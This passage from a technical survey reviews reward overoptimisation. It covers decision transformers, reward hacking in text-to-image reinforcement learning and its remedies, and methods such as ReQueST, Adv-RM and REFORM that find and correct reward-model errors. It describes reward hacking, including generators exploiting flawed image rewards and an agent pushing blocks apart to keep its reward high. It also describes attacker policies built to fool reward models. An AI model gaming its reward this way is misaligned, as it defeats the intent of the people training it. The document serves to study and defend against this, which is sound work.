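A decision transformer generates actions without searching. It is a sequence model, like a language model, but trained on recorded trajectories, each labelled with its total reward, or return. To get good behaviour, the user enters a high return, and the model generates the actions that usually accompany it. On the nine locomotion datasets that Janner and colleagues report, it averaged 74.7, slightly less than Diffuser.

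*Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, a forum post, describes three ways to choose which return to request. The user can ask for a fixed return or for a high percentile of the returns seen so far, and the post likens the percentile method to quantilisation. Alternatively, the software can draw the return at random, with each value weighted by $e^{\text{return}}$, which gives the tilted distribution. The post argues for the percentile because exponential weighting can make a very high-scoring action common even if people rarely took it.

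None of these methods corrects errors in the reward. If a reward model supplied the returns, conditioning on a high return produces trajectories that the reward model overrated along with the good ones. In the earlier example of familiar and unusual outputs, a perfect sequence model conditioned on a score above 5 would do exactly as badly as selection.

Conditioning on a high return can also favour actions that succeeded only by luck. Suppose a risky action gives a return of 10 one time in ten and −10 otherwise, while a safe action always gives 1. In every recording with a return of 10, the robot took the risky action, so a model conditioned on that return will choose it, even though its average return is −8. Guided sampling of whole trajectories can have the same problem, because it raises the probability of lucky events in the environment as well as of good actions. Replanning after every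 step reduces the loss only if the robot can still change course after bad luck.

If the user asks for a higher return than any in the data, probability theory gives no answer. By Bayes' rule, the model should choose trajectories in proportion to

$$p(\tau)\, P(\text{return} = G \mid \tau),$$

but if no trajectory under $p$ can earn $G$, this is zero for all of them. A real network still produces actions, and nothing in its training determines which. It might repeat the best recorded behaviour, or it might do something new and bad. The post expects such models to perform near the top of the human range but not much beyond it, and offers no measurements of requests above that range. A percentile request avoids the problem, since some recorded trajectory always meets it.

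The post suggests going beyond the recordings by letting the model act and adding its own trajectories to the training data, so that the percentile rises over time. It argues that new behaviour, including bad behaviour, might then become common slowly enough for people to intervene. The speed depends on the procedure. If each round replaced all the data with the top 5 per cent, a behaviour could become up to 20 times as common per round and 8,000 times as common after three. The post's simplest safeguard is to keep a fixed share of the training data, perhaps half, from the original human recordings. It proposes experiments to test whether such agents exploit errors in the reward more slowly than ordinary reinforcement learning, but reports no results.

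## Keeping images realistic when a generator is trained on a reward

Image generation makes it easy to see what happens when optimisation leaves the manifold, because a broken picture is easier to recognise than a broken robot plan. Engineers start with a generator that already makes convincing pictures, usually a diffusion model like those used for planning, and train it to raise a score for beauty, human preference or agreement with the prompt. The score normally rises, but after enough training the pictures may have glaring colours, blurred backgrounds or the same face every time.

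### Which reward causes which fault

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the same generator on several rewards to see how each affected its pictures. The generator, Janus-Pro, builds an image from tokens, much as a language model writes text. One reward was HPS, a network trained on people's choices between images. Another was Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the objects named in the prompt appear. A third was ORM, a language model that takes images as input and judges whether a picture matches its prompt. Each run lasted about 3,000 steps, and Hong and colleagues tracked eight measures of quality.

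Training on HPS produced vivid, oversaturated images that depicted the requested objects less accurately. The measures began to collapse soon after step 1,200. Training on the detector or ORM produced simple scenes centred on the objects, with lower aesthetic scores. Every reward also produced structural artefacts, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

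To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one containing artefacts, and checked which image each reward preferred:

| Reward | Clean image scored higher | Tie | Clean image scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 |

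HPS did little better than chance, and the detector and ORM gave most pairs equal scores, so artefacts barely lowered the generator's reward. Bent rackets can appear even when the reward doesn't favour them, because training doesn't push the generator to preserve a quality that doesn't affect the reward.

Hong and colleagues' remedy is ArtifactReward, an extra reward given by the probability that a vision-language model answers "no" when asked whether the picture contains artefacts. They refined the wording of the question automatically, using about 200 labelled images. Before reward training, the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro scored 0.55 for realism, as judged by GPT-4o. Training it on HPS alone lowered the score to 0.47, while training it on both rewards raised the score to 0.66. With the 1-billion-parameter version, however, HPS alone raised realism from 0.36 to 0.45. A reward that clearly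 misses some flaws may still improve a weak generator, at least as judged by GPT-4o.

In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained a generator with a narrow reward for writing legible words in its images, and it produced noisy pictures with blurred backgrounds. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) report in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* that preference rewards tend to make images converge on recurring styles, colours and templates. Rewards that check a rule, such as whether the right number of objects appears, usually cause worse damage, including missing backgrounds and repeated structures.

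### Gradients through the reward or rewards for each step

One way to train a diffusion model on a reward is to use the reward's gradient. If the reward model is a neural network, software can calculate how a change to each pixel would affect the score, then carry this gradient back through the denoising steps to the generator's weights. This is efficient, but it needs a reward with a usable gradient.

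Policy-gradient training needs only the scores, so the reward can also come from a program that counts objects or reads text. The training treats each denoising step as an action and gives a reward for the finished image. The generator's weights determine the mean $\mu$ of the next, slightly cleaner image, and the sampler adds Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2 dt$, so every step has a definite probability. Some newer generators, called flow models, denoise without randomness, so methods such as Flow-GRPO add noise to each step. GRPO then reinforces the steps that led to the better images in the group generated for each prompt.

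Hong and colleagues cite an earlier paper's hypothesis that training through the reward's gradient makes the reward easier to exploit. This is plausible, because the gradient shows how to change each pixel to raise the reward, as it did in the search for fooling images. However, policy-gradient training also degrades images. He and colleagues got blurred backgrounds when training with GRPO, which doesn't use the reward's gradient.

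Gradient methods also differ in how much damage they do. In *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, Kim and Sim (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPS with several of them. On one set of prompts, AlignProp raised the HPS score from 23.57 to 24.93, but the score from PickScore, a preference model not used in training, fell from 20.55 to 20.21. ReFL raised HPS to 34.95, and PickScore rose to 21.96. A fair test of the hypothesis would be to train the same generator on the same reward in both ways, and then ask people to compare images at equal proxy reward.

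### When clipping does not limit good scores

The clip in GRPO, a policy-gradient method, is meant to stop a batch from pushing a step's probability too far in either direction. *GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) found that in flow models it limited decreases but almost never limited increases.

As before, $\rho$ is the ratio of a step's new probability to its old one. For one number in the image, with $\Delta\mu$ the difference between the old and new means and $\epsilon$ the random noise,

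$$\ln \rho = -\frac{(\Delta\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2 dt} - \frac{\Delta\mu\,\epsilon}{\sigma\sqrt{dt}}.$$

The first term equals minus the KL divergence between the old step and the new one, so it is never positive. The second term is random and has mean zero. An image contains thousands of numbers, so if the training code averages $\ln\rho$ over them, the second term nearly cancels and the first remains.

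If the mean of each of 10,000 numbers shifts by 3 per cent of the noise's standard deviation, the average of $\ln\rho$ is centred on −0.00045, with a standard deviation of 0.0003. Flow-GRPO clips at about ±0.0001. The ratio would therefore pass the lower limit about 88 per cent of the time, but the upper limit, which restrains updates towards high-scoring images, only about 3 per cent of the time. When Wang and colleagues measured a real run, no ratios passed the upper limit at any denoising step.

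Their correction, regulated clipping, cancels the negative term in $\ln\rho$ and rescales what remains so that one clipping range suits every step. They also reweight the steps, because gradients at some noise levels were about 20 times as large as at others. This reduced the ratio to about 2.5.

On a text-writing task, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium reached an accuracy of 0.93 with the correction and 0.94 without it. Wang and colleagues also averaged three quality scores not used in training, scaled so that the original generator's average was 1. The corrected run scored 0.99 and the ordinary run 0.88. On GenEval, a benchmark that checks the number, colour and position of objects, these averages were 0.89 and 0.84, so much of the loss in quality remained. Better clipping makes updates steadier, but it can't correct a flawed reward.

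### What a KL penalty costs

A penalty on KL divergence from the original generator protects image quality but slows learning. Liang and colleagues argue that slowing learning is its main effect, because runs with and without the penalty produced images with similar faults when compared at similar rewards. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty acted much like early stopping in language models.

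GARDO tries to avoid the delay by penalising only suspicious images. It calculates each image's uncertainty by taking the share of the batch that the image beats on the proxy reward and subtracting the average share it beats on two other reward models, Aesthetic Score and ImageReward. If an image beats 95 per cent of the batch on a proxy for legible text but only 20 and 30 per cent on the other two, its uncertainty is $0.95 - 0.25 = 0.70$. An equally legible image that beats 90 and 80 per cent on the other two has an uncertainty of 0.10. The KL penalty applies only to the most uncertain 10 per cent or so of images.

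He and colleagues also replace the reference with a copy of the current generator whenever the divergence exceeds a threshold or enough steps have passed. To keep the images varied, they multiply each positive advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, measured with the features of a vision network. They leave negative advantages unchanged so that bad images get no credit for being unusual.

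The table shows results after 2,000 steps of training on GenEval. The other columns show metrics that were not part of the reward, and higher is better in every column.

| Training | GenEval | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium) | 0.63 | 22.40 | 0.83 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No penalty | 0.94 | 22.06 | 0.79 | 6.91 | 15.9 |
| KL penalty on every image | 0.81 | 22.50 | 0.97 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
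| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

GARDO learned the task as quickly as training without a penalty and preserved much more of the image quality. On the text task, accuracy after 600 steps was 0.92 both with GARDO and without a penalty, but 0.86 with the ordinary penalty. GARDO also generalised well on a counting task. After training on prompts for one to nine objects, it drew ten correctly 38 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent without a penalty and 1 per cent for the original generator.

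Even so, the ordinary penalty beat GARDO on four of the five held-out quality scores for GenEval. GARDO uses two of those five, Aesthetic Score and ImageReward, to choose which images to penalise, so they are not independent checks. The diversity score also uses the same kind of features as the diversity bonus. The table compares runs after equal training, when the run with the ordinary penalty had learned less, so it doesn't show how good that run's images would be if it trained until it reached 0.95.

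"Uncertainty" is also a loose name for what GARDO's gate detects, which is disagreement among three models. The gate flags an ugly image with perfectly legible text, even though its high text score is correct, because legibility and beauty are different things. A designer may want that image penalised, but as with any ensemble, an image that all three models overrate would escape the penalty.

### Scoring an image by the worst reward nearby

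Kim and Sim's remedy needs no other reward model. It relies on the idea that false peaks in the reward are narrow, so that a slight change to an exploitative image would sharply lower its score. They replace the score of image $x$ with the lowest score within a small distance $\varrho$, which they approximate with one step down the gradient $g$:

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varrho} r(x + \delta) \;\approx\; r\!\left(x - \varrho\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}\right) \;\approx\; r(x) - \varrho\,\lVert g\rVert.$$

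With $\varrho = 0.01$, an image that scores 30 counts as 29 if the gradient there has length 100, while an image that scores 31 counts as 27 if the length is 400. The method also shifts the generator's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the reward, and computes the update at the shifted weights. This step closely resembles the gradient regularisation that Ackermann and colleagues used for language models.

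As evidence, Kim and Sim tracked sharpness, the gap between the ordinary score and the worst one nearby, while training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPS. Sharpness correlated at −0.802 with PickScore and −0.669 with ImageReward. They describe this as a negative correlation with human preference, but PickScore and ImageReward are reward models that only estimate it. The measurements also come from successive stages of training, so sharpness could have risen while quality fell without either causing the other.

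The method improved held-out scores for all four gradient-based training methods that Kim and Sim tried on this generator. The gain was largest for AlignProp, whose PickScore rose from 20.21 to 21.53, and small for ReFL, from 21.96 to 22.13. AlignProp's HPS score also rose, from 24.93 to 32.02. Flattening may therefore have helped partly by making the optimiser work better, as well as by making it exploit fewer of the reward model's errors. A study with 17 people supported the method, though Kim and Sim consider it too small to be conclusive.

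Like gradient regularisation, flattening is unlikely to cure a broad error, such as a reward that rises gently as colours become more saturated.

### Why similar noise can give a very different image

An engineer can also leave the generator's weights unchanged and use the reward's gradient to adjust the random noise from which a single image starts. Earlier methods constrained the noise to try to keep the image realistic. *MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) shows why this isn't enough.

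They consider a simple generator with one number, where each of $T$ steps multiplies the current value by $\theta$ and adds noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Two starting values $z_1$ and $z_2$ end up $\theta^T$ times as far apart on average, and the divergence between their output distributions is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{\theta^{2T}(\theta^2 - 1)}{2\sigma^2(\theta^{2T} - 1)}\,(z_1 - z_2)^2.$$

With 50 steps, $\sigma = 0.1$ and starting values that differ by 0.1, the divergence is about 0.1 nats if $\theta = 1.1$ and about 50 nats if $\theta = 10$. A limit on the change in noise therefore means little unless we know how strongly the generator amplifies that change. Zhai and colleagues also show real examples in which tiny changes to the noise produced markedly different images.

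Fresh noise normally gives a different but good image, so a change in the image isn't necessarily a problem. But the reward's gradient favours any change that raises the score, including changes that lead to strange images.

MIRA therefore penalises the KL divergence between the images that the adjusted noise $z$ would produce and those that the original noise $z_0$ would produce. Nobody can compute this exactly for real images, so MIRA substitutes

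$$\sum_t \sigma_t^2\left(\lVert s(x_t \mid z_0)\rVert^2 - \lVert s(x_t \mid z)\rVert^2\right),$$

where $s$ is the diffusion model's estimate of the gradient of log-probability at step $t$. This quantity can be negative, unlike a true KL divergence, and Zhai and colleagues leave the question of how closely it tracks the real one to future work.

Direct noise optimisation (DNO), which constrains only the noise, raised the average Aesthetic Score from 5.37 to 9.04 on 45 prompts for pictures of animals, but its picture for the prompt "fly" contained no fly. MIRA raised the average only to 5.65 on the same prompts. In a study with 100 volunteers, MIRA's images won 80 per cent of comparisons with DNO's. On a larger generator, SDXL, they won 56 per cent.

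Much of this advantage comes from keeping images close to the generator's ordinary output. Choosing the best of 50 ordinary images (best-of-n) reached an Aesthetic Score of 6.11 in about a third of the time MIRA took. When Zhai and colleagues gave both methods the same time, GPT-4o preferred MIRA's image in only 53 per cent of comparisons. MIRA did much better when the reward was brightness or darkness, winning 82 and 80 per cent of comparisons respectively, perhaps because best-of-n does nothing to prevent washed-out or black pictures when they score highly.

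### Training on several rewards

Another approach is to add a reward for qualities the first one doesn't measure. When Liang and colleagues trained on GenEval alone, the generator drew the right objects against simplified or missing backgrounds. Adding HPS brought back richer scenes and more natural compositions. They report that this delayed and lessened the exploitation, but that shortcuts could still dominate if training went on long enough, so they also recommend stopping early.

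Adding rewards slows progress on each one. With Liang and colleagues' method, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium reached 0.98 on GenEval when trained on GenEval alone, and 0.92 when also trained on HPS and a measure of agreement with the prompt. With GRPO, the scores were 0.96 and 0.77. The drop is smaller with their method partly because it predicts each reward separately, which works better when rewards have different scales. In a plain sum, a reward that ranges from 0 to 1 would outweigh one that ranges from 0.2 to 0.4.

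A second reward helps only with faults that it can detect. When Hong and colleagues combined HPS with the object detector, the images were still oversaturated and had artefacts. The detector does not measure colour, and neither reward reliably detects a duplicated limb.

### How to judge realism

Held-out rewards are the easiest check to run, and they catch many collapses but can miss serious ones. When Wang and colleagues trained on PickScore with ordinary Flow-GRPO, the average held-out score rose to 1.16 times that of the original generator, yet the faces were nearly identical from one random seed to the next and the bodies had distorted proportions. A score for one image at a time can't detect repetition, and models trained on similar human preferences may all give high scores to the same polished look. Rewards can also miss artefacts. In Hong and colleagues' test, ImageReward, the best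 of the existing rewards they tried, scored the clean image higher in only two-thirds of pairs.

Human comparisons have the same difficulty with repetition if people see only one image from each generator. The wording of the question can also affect the result. Zhai and colleagues asked volunteers which image they would prefer to receive, weighing faithfulness to the prompt against beauty, so someone could reasonably choose an attractive image that looks nothing like a photograph. By contrast, they told GPT-4o to avoid overly vibrant colours and oversaturation, which favours a method designed to prevent them. In this case, GPT-4o and the volunteers each preferred MIRA to DNO in 80 per cent of comparisons.

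The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares whole collections of images. Software passes real and generated images through an image classifier, records the classifier's internal features, and calculates their mean $m$ and covariance $C$ for each collection:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert m_1 - m_2\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(C_1 + C_2 - 2(C_1 C_2)^{1/2}\right).$$

A lower FID is better. A generator that repeats one face gets a worse FID because its images' features vary too little. But FID compares only the mean and covariance of the features, and different collections of images can share both. Suppose a feature is −1 in half of all real photographs and +1 in the rest. A generator whose images have normally distributed values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 would get a perfect FID on that feature, although many of its images would have values between −1 and +1, which no real photograph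 has. FID also ignores prompts, so swapping the images generated for "cat" and "dog" would leave it unchanged.

The choice of comparison images matters as much as the distance formula. Zhai and colleagues used CMMD, a newer measure of the distance between collections of images, to compare each method's output with 900 images from the original generator. DNO scored 0.281 and MIRA 0.063. These scores measure drift from the original generator, so a real improvement would also raise them.

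A sensible check would be to show people several images that the trained generator made from the same prompt with different noise, next to a set from the original generator. Asking separately about realism, faithfulness to the prompt and variety would stop an attractive style from hiding a loss in any of the three.

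## Finding the reward model's errors and retraining it

Most of the methods so far leave the reward model unchanged and try to keep the policy away from its errors. Engineers can instead find behaviour that the reward model misjudges, label it correctly and retrain the model on it, which lets the policy improve further. The search that makes optimisation dangerous also helps engineers find these errors, because the behaviour that a flawed reward model scores highest is a good place to look for them.

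The simplest method is the loop that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017, in which people compare clips of the policy's latest behaviour and the reward model is retrained on their comparisons. But the policy has to behave badly before anyone can label that behaviour, which is unacceptable if it means driving off a cliff. People also see only the situations that the policy reaches.

### Asking about imagined behaviour

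In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) avoid both problems by asking about behaviour that has not happened. Their method is ReQueST ("reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization").

It starts with a generative model of trajectories. A policy that acts at random explores the training environment, and the model learns from the recordings:

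$$p(\tau) \propto p(s_0) \prod_t p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

This formula has no factor for the choice of action, so a trajectory in which a car is deliberately steered off the road can be as probable as one in which it is driven well, provided the car moves realistically. The model measures whether behaviour is possible, not whether an expert would be likely to do it, so the search can look for dangerous behaviour.

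The reward model is an ensemble of four classifiers. Each one estimates the probabilities that a step is good, neutral or unsafe, and each category has a fixed reward. In one task these rewards were 1, 0 and −10. If the average probabilities are 0.7 for good, 0.2 for neutral and 0.1 for unsafe, the predicted reward is $0.7 - 1.0 = -0.3$, so a 10% chance that the step is unsafe outweighs a 70% chance that it is good.

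ReQueST then searches for trajectories to show the person. It maximises $J(\tau) + \lambda \ln p(\tau)$, the same form of objective as in planning, with four different choices of $J$:

| What $J$ measures | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Disagreement among the classifiers | Finding behaviour where a label is likely to change the reward model |
| Predicted reward | Catching overrated behaviour before a policy exploits it |
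| Negative predicted reward | Collecting examples of unsafe behaviour, which are rare in ordinary data |
| Distance from behaviour already labelled | Filling gaps, especially early on, when the classifiers' predictions are poor |

The person labels every step of the resulting trajectories, the classifiers retrain on all the labels so far, and the search runs again. The queries also show the person what the reward model has learned. The person can stop when the behaviour with the highest predicted reward looks good, the behaviour with the lowest looks bad, and the uncertain cases are hard for a person to judge too.

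Only then does an agent act, planning with the trajectory model and replanning after every step.

### Results with simulated users

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST in three domains, using a program that knew the true labels in place of the human labeller. They compared its reward models with ones trained on real trajectories, which came either from a policy that maximised the current reward model or from random actions.

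The clearest result came from a navigation task in which a point moves around a square towards a goal and must avoid a trap. The point started in the lower left corner, far from the trap, during training and in the upper right, close to the trap, during testing. The comparison methods never learned about the trap, and their agents fell into it 75 per cent of the time and never reached the goal. ReQueST's reward model recognised every unsafe state in the test data, and its agent never entered the trap.

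The navigation task also shows how a query can expose a state whose reward the model overestimates. The initial demonstrations moved up and to the right until they reached the goal, so the first reward model predicted even higher reward further in that direction. The search for high predicted reward selected the far corner, which the simulated user labelled neutral. Retraining on that label corrected the error before any agent could act on it.

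However, this was an easy test of safety. Each query was a single jump from the starting point to anywhere in the square, with $\lambda$ set to zero. The agent could be at any point in the square, so the search could not produce a meaningless state, and the simulated user always gave the right label.

The second domain was classifying handwritten digits, with only 5 to 9 in the training environment and 0 to 4 in the test. ReQueST did much better than the comparison method, but its generative model had trained on images of all ten digits, so its queries could include digits that weren't available to the comparison method. In the third domain, a top-down video game called Car Racing, ReQueST did better because it searched for many kinds of behaviour, including leaving the road, which the other methods' queries rarely showed.

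When the digit and navigation agents were tested in the situations they had trained in, ReQueST did no better than using real trajectories and sometimes did worse. Imagined behaviour is most useful when an agent will face situations that the available recordings of its behaviour don't cover.

No single kind of query was best in every task. Leaving out the queries chosen for disagreement hurt most clearly on digits and navigation, while leaving out those chosen for low predicted reward hurt most in Car Racing. Queries chosen for novelty helped at first on digits, but later wasted labels on grainy images of the same few digits.

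### How realistic a query should be

The value of $\lambda$ sets how realistic the queries are. Suppose the search has three candidate queries in a driving game, with these invented figures:

| Query | Disagreement | Log-probability | Total at $\lambda = 0$ | Total at $\lambda = 0.01$ | Total at $\lambda = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car in the middle of the road | 0.05 | −10 | 0.05 | −0.05 | **−0.95** |
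| Car sliding towards the edge | 0.40 | −14 | 0.40 | **0.26** | −1.00 |
| Blurred image, half road and half blank | 0.60 | −60 | **0.60** | 0.00 | −5.40 |

With no realism term, the search picks the blurred image. A person can't say whether the driving in it is good, so any label is close to a guess, and no agent will encounter the scene. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the search picks the car in the middle of the road, which a person can label reliably, but the label gives the classifiers almost no new information. At the middle value, the search picks the sliding car, which is both understandable and informative.

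The best setting differed between the three domains. An intermediate $\lambda$ worked best for digits. For navigation, Reddy and colleagues tried only the two extremes, and $\lambda = 0$ was necessary because no realistic single step from the start could reach the trap. Car Racing needed strict feasibility, in which the search chooses only the actions and the trajectory model predicts every later image. Without such constraints, even a high $\lambda$ gave incomprehensible queries.

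The right amount of realism therefore depends on how much the agent's future situations will differ from the recordings, and on whether people can make sense of strange examples. Simulated users can test the first much better than the second.

### A test with people in a 3D world

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replaced the simulated users with paid contractors. The agent saw an arena through a first-person camera and had to collect three apples, one of them behind a gate. In one version, the agent could fall off the edge. In another, the distance between two blocks in the arena determined the reward signal, and touching the blocks counted as unsafe.

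Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring the arena while trying to stay safe. A network trained on recordings of their exploration, about 10 million frames, learned to predict what the camera would show after any sequence of actions. Another contractor then watched short clips generated by this network and rated the reward at every moment of each clip by drawing a curve between −1 and 1. This contractor spent 10 hours rating 500 clips of random behaviour and then 200 that the search had chosen for high or low predicted reward.

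In the arena with a cliff, the finished agent ate two of the three apples on average. An agent that moved at random ate one and fell off in about half of its episodes. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward learned to eat all three, but fell more than 900 times first. ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events during training, all of them contractors' mistakes while recording. Removing the recordings that contained these mistakes made no significant difference to the agent's safety, so the agent could learn to avoid falls without the network being trained on any.

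In the arena with the blocks, the agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning pushed them apart, which kept its reward at the maximum until the end of the episode. Only ReQueST performed the task. Its reward model learned from the contractor's curves instead of the reward signal that the blocks controlled.

Curves were much more useful than simple labels. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten, so a reward model trained on labels of "good", "unsafe" and "neutral" had almost no examples of success, and its agent barely managed to eat one apple. The curves rewarded getting closer to an apple, but this meant an agent could earn reward forever by standing next to one. Rahtz and colleagues fixed this by adding a hand-written bonus of 100 points for a sudden drop in predicted reward near an apple, which usually meant that the agent had eaten it.

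The final agent optimised the reward model only moderately. It sampled 128 random plans and used the one with the highest predicted reward, which is best-of-n with $n = 128$. A planner that followed the reward's gradient might have found errors that two rounds of labelling had missed.

The method also depends on there being warning signs before an accident. A person can mark the approach to a cliff as bad, but a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor becomes unsafe the instant it opens its grip. Rahtz and colleagues suggest recording similar accidents with plastic cups, in the hope that the predictions carry over to porcelain ones.

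### Training a language model to find errors

A written response can't damage anything if nobody acts on it, so engineers working with text can search for the reward model's errors using real outputs. A method called Adv-RM starts with the attack by Bukharin and colleagues described earlier, then uses the attacks to retrain the reward model.

Let $r_1$ be the reward model under attack and $r_2$ another reward model, both scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The attacking policy earns

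$$R_{\mathrm{adv}}(y) = \begin{cases} r_1(y) - \lambda\, r_2(y) & \text{if } r_1(y) > T, \\ r_1(y) - C & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $T$ is the average score of ordinary responses to the same prompt, and $C$ is a penalty large enough to make missing the threshold always the worse result. Bukharin and colleagues used values of $\lambda$ between 8 and 12.

The large weight steers the attacker towards bad responses rather than responses on which the two reward models differ only in degree. Suppose one response scores 1 on $r_1$ and −3 on $r_2$, while another scores 4 and 1. With $\lambda = 1$ the attacker's reward is 4 for the first and 3 for the second, which only slightly favours the response that $r_2$ scores as terrible. With $\lambda = 10$ the rewards are 31 and −6. In a test with a gold reward model, equal weights cut the attack's success rate from 93 to 16 per cent, and removing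 the threshold cut it to zero.

Each successful attack becomes the rejected response in a new training pair, and an above-average response from the ordinary chat model becomes the preferred one. No person checks the pairs. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original comparisons, trained a new reward model from scratch, and attacked it again. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked.

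They then trained policies on the new reward models. With real preference data, the policy kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. In the gold-model experiment, the best score rose only slightly, and the main benefit was that the score declined later and by less. The two rounds raised the total computing time from 224 to 672 GPU-hours. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the policy worse, perhaps because the attacks were similar and the reward model overfitted to them.

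In the experiments, disagreement between reward models was almost uncorrelated with the gold score among ordinary responses (−0.05). Among the attacks, where disagreement was much larger, the correlation was −0.70. Strong disagreement therefore helps to find bad responses, but penalising small disagreements may mostly add noise.

### Steering a response one token at a time

*Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) introduces REFORM, a method that finds a reward model's errors using reward-guided decoding, in which the reward model influences each token a language model chooses. This avoids training an attacker by reinforcement learning.

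To find good responses that the reward model underrates, they start with a policy that normally writes good ones. At each position they take the $k$ most likely next tokens and choose the one that minimises

$$r(x, y_{\text{so far}}) - \alpha \ln \pi(\text{token}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt and the second term favours fluent text. (The published formula has a plus sign, which would favour unlikely tokens and contradict the stated purpose.) To find bad responses that the reward model overrates, they train another policy on the comparisons with the labels swapped, then choose tokens that raise the score.

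REFORM's restriction to likely tokens serves much the same purpose as the $\lambda \ln p(\tau)$ term in ReQueST. It keeps the examples readable, but REFORM will rarely find the gibberish that a less restricted search can reach.

Pathmanathan and Huang did this only for the 5 per cent of training pairs with the lowest loss, because earlier work had found that such pairs strongly influence training. They kept a new response only if it reversed the reward model's ranking of the pair, then retrained the model from scratch on the old and new pairs.

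They tested the retrained reward models on two safety datasets with four changes to the text: padding, capital letters, repetition and misspelling. On average, the retrained models lost less accuracy than the originals, although they did slightly worse with capital letters. Accuracy on unchanged text fell from 63.3 to 62.7 per cent on one dataset and from 68.8 to 67.0 per cent on the other. With 512 test pairs, each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so these falls may be noise.

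Policies trained with the new reward models wrote slightly less harmful responses, as judged by Google's Gemini. The experiments did not push optimisation far enough to show whether overoptimisation would start later. Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge that generating every possible failure may be infeasible, and they do not claim general robustness.

### Updating the reward model throughout training

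Retraining a whole reward model after every policy update would take too much compute. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, a method that updates only a small part of the reward model. R2M gives the reward model the policy's hidden states, which are its internal representations of a response. These change as the policy changes, so they may carry information about its drift that the words alone do not.

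R2M adds a small network that extracts relevant information from the hidden states, then mixes this information with the reward model's usual representation of the response. The weight on the usual representation starts at 100%, falls to 50% midway through training, and keeps falling to a set minimum.

After each policy update, R2M takes the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt and treats them as the preferred and rejected responses in a new comparison. It then trains the added network and the final scoring layer on these pairs, leaving the rest of the reward model frozen. An extra term in the loss encourages one response in each group to stand out from the others.

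The table gives win rates in per cent. One column is for chat, measured on a standard benchmark, and the other is for summaries of Reddit posts.

| Training | Chat, 3B policy | Chat, 8B policy | Summaries, 2.8B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 15.8 | 22.6 | 42.3 |
| GRPO, fixed reward model | 25.6 | 32.6 | 75.2 |
| GRPO, only the scoring layer updated | 27.8 | 33.9 | 67.0 |
| GRPO with R2M, added parts untrained | 19.4 | 27.0 | 51.1 |
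| GRPO with R2M | 30.9 | 39.4 | 81.0 |

In a related set of runs, R2M also raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons labelled by GPT-4, from 72.3 per cent to between 77 and 79 per cent. When Huang and colleagues replaced the hidden states with random noise, the policy did worse than with a fixed reward model, so the hidden states seem to supply useful information.

It is less clear that R2M finds the errors that matter most. The new labels come from the reward model's own scores, so if it consistently overrates long answers, it will tend to label them as preferred and the update will strengthen the bias. Training on its own rankings can average out inconsistent errors but offers no way to correct consistent ones. The third row of the table shows the risk, since updating the scoring layer from its own rankings did 8 points worse on summaries than leaving the reward model alone.

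### Labels from people and automatic low scores

Adv-RM and REFORM assume that they already know which response is worse. Conservative objective models, a technique for finding designs from a fixed set of past measurements, go further and treat every high-scoring result of the search as suspect. While the model learns to predict the measurements, a search repeatedly changes known designs to raise the predicted score, and training adds the penalty

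$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{search}}[\hat r(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{data}}[\hat r(x)]\right).$$

Retraining lowers the scores of the designs the search finds and raises those of the recorded designs, while the ordinary prediction error term keeps the recorded designs' scores close to their measured values. The result resembles pessimism, except that the network learns to give lower scores instead of having a penalty subtracted from them afterwards.

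Automatic low scores take so few resources that they can be applied at every training step, but they penalise discoveries as well as exploits. Suppose a search finds 1,000 unfamiliar outputs with high scores, of which 900 are bad and 100 are excellent. Correct human labels would fix the 900 errors and confirm the 100 successes. Automatic low scores would fix the same errors but train the reward model to score the 100 excellent outputs as bad. Designers who only want reliable behaviour may accept this, but a system trained this way would give a low score to an unfamiliar, excellent move like AlphaGo's Move 37.

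Adv-RM reduces the risk by requiring a second reward model to give the response a very low score. Four human annotators checked the attacks on three leading reward models, judging 50 examples per method. They agreed that the attack was the worse response in 100, 83 and 79 per cent of cases. If the pairs added to training were similar to these, up to about a fifth of the automatic labels could be wrong or doubtful.

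A reasonable compromise is to label the obvious cases automatically and have people label the unclear ones. Pathmanathan and Huang used automatic labels to keep costs down, and say their method would also work with further human annotation.

### Does repeated relabelling converge?

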